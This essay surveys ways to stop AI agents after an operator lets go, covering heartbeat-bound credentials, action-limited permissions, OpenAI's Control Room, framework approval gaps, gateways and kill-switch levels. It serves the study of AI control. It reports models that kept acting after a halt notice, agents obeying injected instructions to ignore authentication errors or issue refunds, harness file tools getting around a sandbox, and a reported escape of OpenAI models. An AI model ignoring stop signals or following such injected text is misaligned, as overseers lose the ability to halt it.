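Computer scientists Gray and Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. If a server loses contact with a computer that holds a lease, the server only has to wait for the lease to expire.

Many agents already work with permissions that expire after a set time. OAuth, a widely used system for giving a program access to a user's account on another service, issues digital keys that typically last 15 to 60 minutes. An agent that received a one-hour key just before its operator left could keep using it for nearly an hour afterward.

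The obvious remedy is a much shorter lease that heartbeats can keep renewing. Suppose a heartbeat arrives every 10 seconds and renews the agent's permission for 30 seconds. The agent can miss two in a row and carry on, but it has to stop if it misses a third. Once the heartbeats stop, it has at most 30 seconds left.

### Credentials that need a fresh heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies this idea to agents that start other agents. In his example, a coding assistant starts 50 helpers to repair a company's software and then begins producing patches with security flaws. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the helpers still hold one-hour keys and go on installing bad code. Deochake calls them "zombie agents". His design works as follows:

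1. Before work begins, the parent agent creates a signing key for each child and a credential that ties the child to that parent. The services that the children will use store the parent's public key, which lets them check the parent's signatures but not forge them.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to its children.
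3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat and returns both with its credential.
4. The service compares the heartbeat's period with its own clock and refuses the child if the heartbeat is more than three periods old. It also checks both signatures and confirms that the credential belongs to this parent.

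The service can do all this without contacting anyone else, so the check works even when the service can't reach the rest of the company over the network. Nobody has to send a cancellation, because the parent's last heartbeat soon becomes too old once the parent stops signing. The child can't make that heartbeat look newer, because the parent has signed the period number, and it can't reuse an earlier proof, because the random number changes each time.

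Deochake shows that a child can keep working after its parent stops for at most

W_max + Δh + ε

where W_max is the freshness window (the greatest age at which services accept a heartbeat), Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the error in the service's clock. He recommends an interval of 10 seconds. With a freshness window of 30 seconds and accurate clocks, the worst case is 40 seconds.

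The interval appears in the sum because services count whole periods. If the operator shuts the parent down just after it signs heartbeat 100, services will accept that heartbeat for the rest of period 100 and for the next three periods, which is almost 40 seconds. If the shutdown comes at the end of period 100, the child has about 30 seconds left.

Clock error matters mainly for machines that have been offline for a long time. A service whose clock is 15 seconds slow could accept a dead parent's heartbeat for up to 55 seconds. Ordinary synchronization over the internet keeps clocks within about a tenth of a second of the correct time. An uncorrected computer clock drifts by less than two seconds a day, so it would take more than two weeks to fall 30 seconds behind. A fast clock makes the service refuse heartbeats too early.

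### What happened in the tests

Deochake first timed the cutoff without any real AI agents. Children lost access after 39.2 seconds with ten-second heartbeats, against a limit of 40, and after 7.8 seconds with two-second heartbeats, against a limit of 8. In one test with a grandchild agent, the cutoff came at 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit, possibly because of a delay in the measurement.

He then had five agents, running on the language model GPT-4o-mini, work continuously with files, databases and shell commands in a sealed-off environment, and killed the agent that directed them. With one-hour OAuth keys, the five agents took 175 more actions in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended. With heartbeats set to give a 20-second limit, they took 48 actions in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The agents took about four actions a second in both cases, so the heartbeats reduced the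 total only by stopping them sooner. At that rate, the agents with OAuth keys would have taken about 14,000 actions by the end of the hour.

In another test, an attacker sent an agent a message telling it to ignore all authentication errors and keep going. When the only defense was safety rules inside the agent's own software, the agent obeyed and carried out 20 actions after it should have stopped. With heartbeats, it still obeyed, but all ten actions it tried after its heartbeat expired failed. The heartbeat check works here because the service makes it, without relying on the agent's cooperation.

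Deochake also tested a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels. After he killed the one at the top, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds. The delay didn't add up from level to level, so a hierarchy with more levels need not take longer to stop.

Deochake's headline 90-fold improvement over OAuth comes from comparing 40 seconds with an hour. Some companies already use certificates that last five minutes, and 40 seconds is only a 7.5-fold improvement over those. The tests ran on one desktop computer, partly with simulated network delays, so they don't show how heartbeats would travel between data centers in different countries. The checks added little time, though. Five typical tasks took 19.70 seconds in total with heartbeats and 19.56 without.

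### A person still has to be tied to the root

The heartbeat in the system Deochake describes comes from a parent agent, not a person, so the system is in effect a good way to make a kill switch reach every helper. A person or monitoring program still has to notice the trouble and shut down the agent at the top.

It would work as a hold-to-run control only if the heartbeat at the root of the hierarchy depended on a person. For example, the root's signing key could be kept on the operator's computer and used only while a sensor detects the operator, as in the proposal by Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary. When the operator left, the signatures would stop, and all the agents below the root would soon lose their access.

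The sensor's delay would then matter more than the heartbeat's. If the operator has to confirm their presence every ten minutes and leaves right after doing so, the root keeps signing for ten minutes, and the agents can work for up to 40 seconds after that. An agent that takes five actions a second could take 3,200 actions in those 640 seconds. Shortening the heartbeat interval to two seconds would cut only 32 seconds, or 160 actions.

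A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance, which Deochake suggests for planned disconnections and as a buffer against lost messages. He says the buffer doesn't weaken safety, because the operator can replace the parent's heartbeat key. But every service then has to be told about the new key, and the design was supposed to make such messages unnecessary. A buffer of three heartbeats would extend the worst case from 40 seconds to 70. An operator who signed 2,880 heartbeats before going home would keep the agents running for eight hours, much as a flagstick kept a Tangara's pedal down. Deochake therefore advises keeping the supply small.

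### Counting actions instead of seconds

An agent can do a lot within a 40-second limit. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that time limits suit people, who might make one request a second, but are a poor fit for agents that make hundreds. He proposes permissions that expire after a fixed number of actions, n. The agent then has to ask for a new one, and the authority refuses if it has withdrawn its consent in the meantime. The agent can therefore take at most n actions after the withdrawal, however fast it works.

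With a lease, the maximum number of unauthorized actions is the agent's speed multiplied by the length of the lease. Parakhin compares these limits, and two others, in a simulation of a single agent that updates sales records. The agent takes 100 actions per "tick", a unit of time with no fixed length. The authority withdraws permission at the start, when the full lease remains.

| How the permission ends | Most actions possible after withdrawal | Actions in the simulation |
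|---|---|---|
| A lease of 60 ticks runs out | Speed × length of lease | 6,000 |
| The agent checks every 23 ticks whether it still has permission | Speed × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 |
| The authority sends a cancellation, which takes 5 ticks to arrive | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| A permission for 50 actions runs out | 50 | 50 |

All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but can't show how often real agents would reach these limits. One of the matches is also less exact than it looks, because Parakhin's prediction for the agent that checks every 23 ticks uses a network delay of one tick. The scenario's settings give a delay of five ticks, which would make the prediction 2,800.

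The same arithmetic applies to Deochake's credentials. An agent that takes 5 actions a second and keeps its access for 40 seconds after its parent stops can take 200 actions in that time. With a permission good for only 20 actions, the same agent could take at most 20, and usually fewer, since it will probably have used some already.

For slow agents, a limit on actions can be worse than a limit on time. Parakhin also simulated ten agents at a bank, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. After the authority withdrew permission, agents with 60-action permissions took about 32 unauthorized actions in total, compared with about 30 for agents with leases. The timing favored the leases, which had only 20 of their 120 ticks left when the withdrawal came. But the weakness is real, because an agent that acts once an hour could take 20 hours to use up a 20-action permission and keep acting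 while its operator slept.

Designers can avoid this by setting both limits and ending the permission when the agent reaches either one. If n is the action limit, T is the time limit and v is the agent's speed, the agent can take at most n or v × T actions, whichever is smaller. With limits of 20 actions and 40 seconds, the fast agent gets 20 actions and the hourly one gets at most one.

A cap on the number of actions also counts a spelling correction the same as a command that deletes a database. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the n actions that do the most damage. For payments, a limit on the total amount would be more useful than a limit on the number. The cap applies to each permission separately, so an agent that holds ten 20-action permissions, or starts ten helpers with one each, could take 200 actions. An agent that has lost its permission still has the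 information it has already read.

If the agent uses several services, they also need a shared counter that all of them can reach. Otherwise, each service would count only its own requests and might allow the full 20. Deochake's heartbeats don't have this problem, because each service needs only a clock and a stored key. Neither kind of limit affects actions that bypass the check.

The fewer actions each permission covers, the more often the agent has to renew it. With 50 actions per permission, Parakhin puts the overhead of renewing at 2 percent. With 10 actions, it is 10 percent. A permission for a single action would come closest to the Uzi's grip safety, but the agent would have to ask before every action. If a person had to answer each time, this would be an approval prompt.

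### The price of a strict limit

A strict limit also produces more false releases. Suppose an agent is sent a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the network randomly loses 1 percent of them, and the agent stops after missing three in a row. The chance of losing any given three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A million heartbeats take about 116 days, so the agent would stop by mistake about once in that time.

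One false stop every four months is easy to tolerate. But a company that runs 1,000 such agents would have about 8.6 false stops a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one and restart the agent.

Tolerating one more miss makes false stops much rarer. Deochake's recommended settings cut an agent off only after four misses in a row, which happens once in 100 million heartbeats. A single agent would then stop falsely about once every 32 years, and a group of 1,000 agents would have a false stop about every 12 days. But the worst-case delay after a real release rises from 30 seconds to 40, which lets an agent that takes five actions a second take 50 more.

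Deochake also simulated lost heartbeats, with 100 agents over 100 periods. When the network lost 10 percent of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15 percent of requests, or about 15 if each agent made one request per period. Four misses in a row would explain only about one of these. Most of the others probably came from agents that missed their first heartbeat and had nothing to show the services, which alone would produce about eleven refusals. If so, the simulation exaggerates the problem, because an agent that can't start hasn't left any work half finished.

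All these calculations assume that heartbeats go missing independently, but real networks often fail all at once, when a cable breaks or a server crashes. Suppose the network still loses 1 percent of heartbeats, but only during outages that last a minute each. There would be about 14 outages a day, and each would block six heartbeats in a row. An agent that could expect one false stop in 116 days would now have about 14 a day. Waiting for a fourth miss before stopping wouldn't help either. To get through a one-minute outage, the agent would have to tolerate six misses, which would raise the worst-case delay after a real release to 70 seconds.

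A shared outage also stops every agent that depends on the same link. The company with 1,000 agents would lose them all at once, possibly mid-task, rather than one at a time as with random losses. Deochake acknowledges that a whole group of legitimate agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, and calls this unacceptable for critical work.

He suggests sending each heartbeat by two routes. If each route loses 1 percent independently, only one heartbeat in 10,000 goes missing. The second route doesn't help if both run through the same data center and it fails. He also simulated agents that pass heartbeats to each other. When each agent passed them to three others, about 11 percent were permanently cut off, and making the connections more reliable did not help them. When each passed them to five others, every agent stayed connected.

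A limit on actions leaves even less room for an outage. An agent that takes five actions a second uses up a 20-action permission in four seconds, so a five-second network failure would stop it. It could ask for its next permission before the current one runs out, but if it already holds the next permission when its operator lets go, it can take up to 20 more actions.

An operator whose agents keep stopping for no good reason will be tempted to allow longer gaps or to sign heartbeats in advance. Owners of cheap mowers have a similar reason to tie down the bar. A limit that is slightly too long may therefore be safer than a very strict one that people get around.

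### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has a central system that stops agents about as fast as Deochake's credentials do. According to the company's November 2026 post *Control Room*, the system tracks jobs running its research models, including agents in training and testing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, describes its wider defenses, such as sandboxes that confine models during research.

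*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how a job is stopped. A monitoring model reads the supervised model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, raises an alarm or pauses the job on its own. To stop a job, it sends the job's ID number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of permissions, which can be out of date. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

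At five actions a second, an agent could take 175 actions in 35 seconds, close to the 200 it could take under Deochake's recommended settings. But the two periods start at different moments. OpenAI's 35 seconds begin once a person decides to stop the job or a monitor triggers the stop, so Control Room is a kill switch. If the monitor takes an hour to detect a problem, the agent can keep acting for an hour and 35 seconds.

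Control Room behaves like a hold-to-run control in one respect. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An attacker therefore can't free an agent by disabling Control Room, though a fault in this one system could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research jobs at once. But the signal that keeps the jobs running comes from a working server, so if all the supervisors went home, the jobs would continue for as long as Control Room stayed up and the monitor found nothing wrong.

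## Where the block must sit to stop every action

OpenAI's Control Room stops a job by blocking any further output from the model. The job can't choose a new action after that, but a command it has already started on another computer may keep running, no matter how quickly the output is blocked.

The part to block is easy to find on the Uzi because every shot requires the sear to let the bolt move forward. The grip safety locks the sear. An AI agent usually has several ways to do the same thing. To delete a customer's record, it might call the company's database tool, run a typed command, click through the staff's web page, or ask a helper agent to do it. Blocking only the database tool leaves the other three routes open.

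Security engineers call the solution complete mediation, meaning every action has to pass a check before it can affect anything outside the agent. The Uzi has this property because of how its parts fit together. With an agent, somebody has to build the check and then make sure nobody adds a route around it.

### Asking the agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent would be to tell its language model to stop, since the model chooses every action and so might seem to correspond to the Uzi's bolt. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tried this on agents that were checking the health of a server. After their first or second command, the agents received a notice that the operation was halted and that they should issue no further commands.

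OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop for the notice in any of the 40 trials. When it appeared at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the health check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of its trials on the same task.

Munirathinam then moved the stop into the program that runs the model, and that program ended the agent's work as soon as it detected the notice. This worked in all 120 trials, with six models. When the models had to stop themselves, they did so only 23 percent of the time on the same task. The difference is unsurprising, because the models could not affect whether the program stopped them. Newer models may well be more obedient, but people need a stop most when the agent is misbehaving.

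Ending the agent's loop prevents its next action but may not end the current one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines the harness, the program that carries out the actions a model requests. According to Joshi, a stop has to cover running tools, open approval requests, helper agents and any further requests to the model. In one mode of Joshi's own harness, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced a report that the command had been aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three tries.

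Joshi also warns that if a sandbox confines only the commands an agent runs, the harness's built-in file tools can still reach files the sandbox was meant to hide.

### What agent frameworks do after a stop

Many developers build agents with a framework, which supplies ready-made approval prompts, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop*, published by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan in July 2026, tests whether these controls do what their names suggest. Khan thinks an operator would reasonably expect four things:

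1. While the agent waits for a person's decision, none of the actions under the operator's control goes ahead.
2. An action that the person rejects never happens.
3. When the agent resumes, it doesn't repeat an action it has already taken.
4. Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that job takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers it from the controls' names, their documentation and the advice that developers receive.

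The tests covered six frameworks and used no language model. Each test was a small program in which an action, such as sending an email, only added a line to a log. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, then checked when the line appeared and how many times. Because the programs were deterministic, Khan could attribute a failure to the framework rather than to an unpredictable model.

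| Failure | Frameworks that failed | Frameworks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel action goes ahead during an approval pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | None; CrewAI asks for review only after the action, so it has no such pause |
| An earlier action repeats when the agent resumes | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
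| An action takes effect after a reported cancellation | All six | LangGraph, Microsoft and OpenAI passed with tools that Python can interrupt |
| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI; CrewAI reports the timeout late, after the action has taken effect |

The first failure is the most serious. Suppose an agent asks for permission to issue a refund and, in the same step, emails the customer to say that the money is on its way. The framework pauses only the branch of the program that contains the refund, so the email goes out while the operator is still reading the prompt, and rejecting the refund can't recall the email.

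The parallel action finishes before the framework can accept a decision, so a quicker operator wouldn't help. Khan confirmed the pattern with 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did. The approval prompt worked like a grip safety that locks only one of a gun's two bolts.

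The timeout results suggest that these faults are avoidable. OpenAI's framework, for example, doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt. This may annoy developers, but it keeps them from relying on a limit that wouldn't stop the tool.

### How often the fault appears with real models

Khan connected four language models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times to see whether real agents would trigger the first failure. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the system was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none. Whenever a model requested a consequential action alongside another one, the action went ahead, and the models differed only in how often they made such requests.

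The 215 runs are about 18 percent of the total, but this isn't an estimate for everyday use, because Khan picked three tasks that were especially likely to cause the problem. On ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Of their 71 sets of requests with a consequential action, none also included a harmless lookup, the combination that had caused the leaks. However, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions at once in nine of its 52 sets. Khan concludes that the everyday fault is "latent", meaning that it exists but seldom shows.

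This is only partly reassuring, because it depends on how the models tend to behave and on the kind of work they do. When a job had two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause the problem. When a support ticket contained a hidden malicious instruction, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Many companies now use newer models, which could request more or fewer actions at once.

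Khan also found 13 public bug reports about related failures, including repeated actions and cancellations that didn't work. None describes an action going ahead while somebody was deciding whether to allow it. Either such failures are rare or operators don't notice them. The second explanation is plausible, since an operator who rejects a request has little reason to check whether something else happened in the meantime.

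### A gate outside the framework

When an approval shares a step with another action, the framework can make the other action wait, which loses the speed of working in parallel. It can let the action go ahead, as the five frameworks do. Or the action can go to a separate checkpoint that tests whether the operator has decided.

Khan built such a checkpoint, called SoundGate, as a small program outside the framework. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the job's identity, a name for the action and whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through these rules in order:

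1. If somebody has canceled the job, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action for this job, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after the gate releases the action. The framework can still start an action at the wrong moment, but the action then waits at the gate while the agent can keep reading and calculating. If the tool can't reach the gate, it must not act, so a broken gate stops the agent's work.

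With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also tested the gate on 20 customer-service conversations. It released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent tried to make and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The conversations lasted 30 to 40 seconds, so nobody would notice the delay. Twenty changes are too few to show that the gate never blocks legitimate work, but they suggest that the delay is no reason to go without a gate.

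The gate is also a single part that everything depends on, so bugs in it matter. Khan found and fixed two during development, using tests and formal checks of the gate's logic. One could have released the same action twice.

All these results assume that every action goes through the gate. The code that connects a tool to the gate is only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to apply it to every tool that can change something, because any tool they miss will bypass the gate. In a large company's software, finding all these tools is most of the work.

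Khan's solution is to have the operating system block the tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to anything else, so somebody can fix it. This is probably as close as software comes to the Uzi's bolt. But it covers only actions that use the network, so tools that write to shared files or pass data to other programs on the same computer need further restrictions.

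Even when every tool is connected, the gate can't recall an action it has already released, just as the grip safety can't stop a bolt that has passed the sear. It also doesn't check requests that only read information, so an agent could keep reading private documents after its operator leaves.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes checks at seven points in an agent's working loop, with other possible responses besides allowing or denying an action. Earlier checks could catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it. But only the last check, where the action takes effect, has to cover every route, because any action the earlier checks miss must still pass that one.

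SoundGate, as Khan tested it, enforces approvals and cancellations, so an agent doing work that needs no approval would continue after its operator fell asleep. A designer could make it a hold-to-run control by having the gate block every action unless it has recently received a heartbeat, a signal repeated while the operator holds the switch. Canceling the job after a missed heartbeat would be simpler, but the gate keeps blocking a canceled job, so a brief network failure would mean starting again.

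### Permission spread across several gateways

A large company may need many gates, perhaps run by different departments. These gates often keep their own copies of each agent's permissions so they don't have to query a central server for every request. To stop an agent, the company then has to update every copy of that agent's permissions.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the withdrawal of a permission into six stages. The issuer records the withdrawal, queues a message about it, and gets confirmation that the message has arrived. The receiving server then stores the message, every gateway starts to enforce the withdrawal, and finally somebody verifies that no further actions took effect during a set period. A system that reports success at any of the first four stages may be reporting it too early.

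Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with eight gateways on a network of 16 machines. Two receiving servers each passed messages to four of the gateways. The researchers cut the link between one server and its gateways, then withdrew an agent's permission. Both servers confirmed and stored the withdrawal message, but the four gateways that never received it accepted all 112 requests sent to them, out of 225 in total. Every accepted request created a file or a database entry.

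The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines. After the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every request. Almost exactly half the requests had got through because half the gateways were cut off. The experiment shows that a company can receive every confirmation it expects while half its gateways are still open, but not how often such links fail.

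The team also tried this with an agent that chose its own actions in response to what happened. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more requests and the gateways refused them all. When the link was cut, it made 344 more requests, which all got through, and 145 of them changed something. The agent completed only four of its 60 tasks, but an agent that fails at its tasks can still damage files.

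This is one of the best arguments for a hold-to-run control in a large system. If each gateway had needed a fresh heartbeat to stay open, the broken link would have closed the four gateways instead of leaving them open. However, an ordinary network failure would close them too.

Closing a gateway also doesn't stop work it has already let through. If an agent has told a remote computer to copy a million files, the computer may keep copying after every gateway has closed. To be stopped, the computer must receive a separate command, or the copying job must keep checking whether it still has permission.

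A helper agent may work for several people. Suppose Alice and Bob supervise separate agents that use the same helper. If Alice lets go, a system that shuts down everything below her agent will also take the helper away from Bob. In a replay of agent workflows, *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) counted 320 cases in which this method would have cut off a shared agent that still had permission from another source. A shutdown can also miss agents when a helper passes work to another organization, if it covers only the agents in the first company's records.

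The remedy is to stop only agents with no remaining chain of permission back to a trusted source. When two people let go at the same moment, the system has to remove both permissions before it checks what is left. If it considers Alice's and Bob's releases separately, it will find each time that the helper still has the other person's permission, and the helper will keep running with nobody supervising it.

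Even if the calculation is right, the helper may keep working on a job for Alice after she lets go, because Bob's permission keeps it active. To prevent this, its permissions would have to be tied to particular jobs as well as to the helper.

### Blocking at the tool, credential, network, cloud or chip

A tool gate is only one place to put a block. Feldgoise and colleagues sort AI kill switches by level, from the hardware up to the software that lets an AI system act. Each level has an owner who can carry out the shutdown, and that owner may not be the company that developed the AI. Most levels offer both narrow and broad measures. A network owner can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a data center owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

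The same distinctions apply to a hold-to-run control, which could block an agent in any of these places when its operator lets go.

| Where the block sits | What it stops | What may continue | Who else it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Actions that pass through the tool's gate | Actions by any other route | Usually nobody |
| Credential | New requests to services that check the credential | Requests at gateways that haven't heard, or with another credential | Other agents that share the credential |
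| Network | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses | Work on the agent's own computer and jobs already running elsewhere | Other programs that use the same connection |
| Cloud | The agent's program, or its access to the model | Copies with another provider and jobs already running elsewhere | Other programs on the same account |
| Chip | All computing on that chip | Copies on other chips and jobs already running elsewhere | Every customer whose work is on the chip |

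Blocks near the top of the table can be precise because the tool's gate can identify the agent and the action it requests. Cutting off a chip stops the agent whatever route it was using, but it is an imprecise way to stop one agent, as is withholding the chip's license. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among ways to restrict what whole data centers do.

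If the operator has only gone to lunch, blocking the agent's tools and credentials should be enough. Shutting down the whole data center would needlessly destroy other people's work. Feldgoise and colleagues think a broader and more disruptive shutdown may be justified when an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its company's knowledge, and that this may take several kill switches and more coordination.

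Such an escape is a practical concern. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). In August the company was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026).

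Using several levels helps only if each can stop the agent on its own. Neither the pedal nor the handle on the Tangara trains could stop the train alone. When the operator lets go, the tool gate could refuse new actions immediately. A minute later, the agent's credentials could expire and the network could block its connections. A tool that a developer had forgotten to connect to the gate would then keep working for about a minute instead of the whole night.

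## When stopping is itself dangerous

A gun that doesn't fire is usually safe, except for a soldier or police officer who needs the shot. Many other machines are much less safe when they suddenly stop. A drone falls, a car can block an ambulance, and a chemical reactor may overheat. Their designers have to plan what happens after the operator's signal ends, and so do designers of AI agents that change things other people rely on.

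### What a drone does when it loses its signal

A drone's radio link tells it that the pilot's controller is still connected. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, says that aircraft flown beyond the pilot's sight must be able to respond safely if they lose this link. A manual for drone crews from Edinburgh Napier University gives a typical procedure for a small drone:

1. After more than three seconds without control data, the drone enters a failsafe mode.
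2. If it is below 20 meters, it climbs to 20 meters, presumably to clear obstacles. Otherwise it stays at the same height.
3. It flies straight back to the place where it took off.
4. It hovers there for 15 seconds, then gradually descends.
5. Once it has landed, it switches off its motors.

Meanwhile, the crew clears the landing site and checks that the drone is following the procedure. If the link comes back, the pilot can take back control but must land as soon as it is safe to do so, in order to find out what went wrong.

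Cutting the motors as soon as the link fails would be closer to what the Uzi's grip safety does. But a drone that lost power at 20 meters would hit whatever was below it about two seconds later, at roughly 70 kilometers an hour. A few seconds of radio interference would be enough to cause a crash.

When a drone loses its signal, its job ends, but it keeps flying until it is on the ground. Hovering avoids a crash for a while but drains the battery. Landing immediately could put the drone on a road or in a lake. Returning to the takeoff point is often the best choice because the crew already knows the drone can land there.

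Larger aircraft can follow a planned route when they lose their link. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2023) describes a drone that lost its satellite link while supporting the Border Force over the English Channel. It switched to its return mode and followed a route set in advance for a lost link, which kept it inside its designated airspace. A backup satellite channel came online about two minutes later. Shutting off the engine at once would have left little time for the backup to take over.

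A planned return works only if the drone can still follow the plan, so a motor cutoff is useful as a last resort. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* describes a 95-kilogram drone that went out of control during a demonstration in southern England in July 2019. The pilot operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport, and fell when its battery ran out. It landed in a field 700 meters outside the area set aside for the flight and about 40 meters from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. A working kill switch would also have made the drone fall, but probably much closer to the area set aside for it.

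### Cars that move again after stopping

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still be dangerous. The shoulder of a highway is usually safer than a traffic lane, but a car whose steering has failed may have to stop in the lane.

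On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six meters. Perez notes that California then suspended Cruise's driverless taxi permits.

Pulling over after a collision normally makes sense, because another car might hit one stopped in traffic. But this taxi should have stayed where it was, and its software evidently didn't recognize that a person was underneath. An AI agent that takes cleanup steps after its operator lets go could make a similar mistake, especially if the operator let go because the agent had misunderstood the situation.

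### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Two years later, driverless taxis in San Francisco caused trouble by staying where they were. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. The request is a kind of approval prompt, and waiting is a sensible default for a single car that is unsure.

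Waymo (2026) told California's regulator what happened when many of its cars sent requests to remote workers at once. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had few problems until about five o'clock, when requests rose well above normal. The remote workers took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car was counted as unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

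Ordinary congestion, rather than dark traffic lights, caused some of these stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But a small share of failures can do a lot of harm when the cars block streets during an emergency.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes some of that harm. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to spend time moving another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

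Suspending the service didn't immediately clear the streets. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, but the city received the most reports between six and eight in the evening. Some cars were blocking each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

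Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to request help at these lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue by removing a human check. The change is probably an improvement, given how many dark intersections the cars had already crossed, but it relies more on the cars' judgment.

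California has also adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials electronically order cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

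Three days later, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks show. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor says that cars also stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. There was no power cut this time, so the cars needed a way to get out of a crowd as well as a fix for dark traffic lights.

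A company with many AI agents could have the same problem. If a shared service fails and every agent stops to ask for help, the people answering may get far more requests than they can handle. Each agent may be following its own safety rules by waiting, but still be holding up work that somebody needs.

### Shutting down a chemical plant in order

Chemical plants have dealt with dangerous stops for much longer. Perez calls their solution a sequenced shutdown. A plant may contain hot material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and suddenly cutting the power or closing a valve can release it. If a reaction gives off heat, for example, operators might stop adding ingredients but keep the cooling pumps running, because switching off the pumps at the same time could let the reactor overheat.

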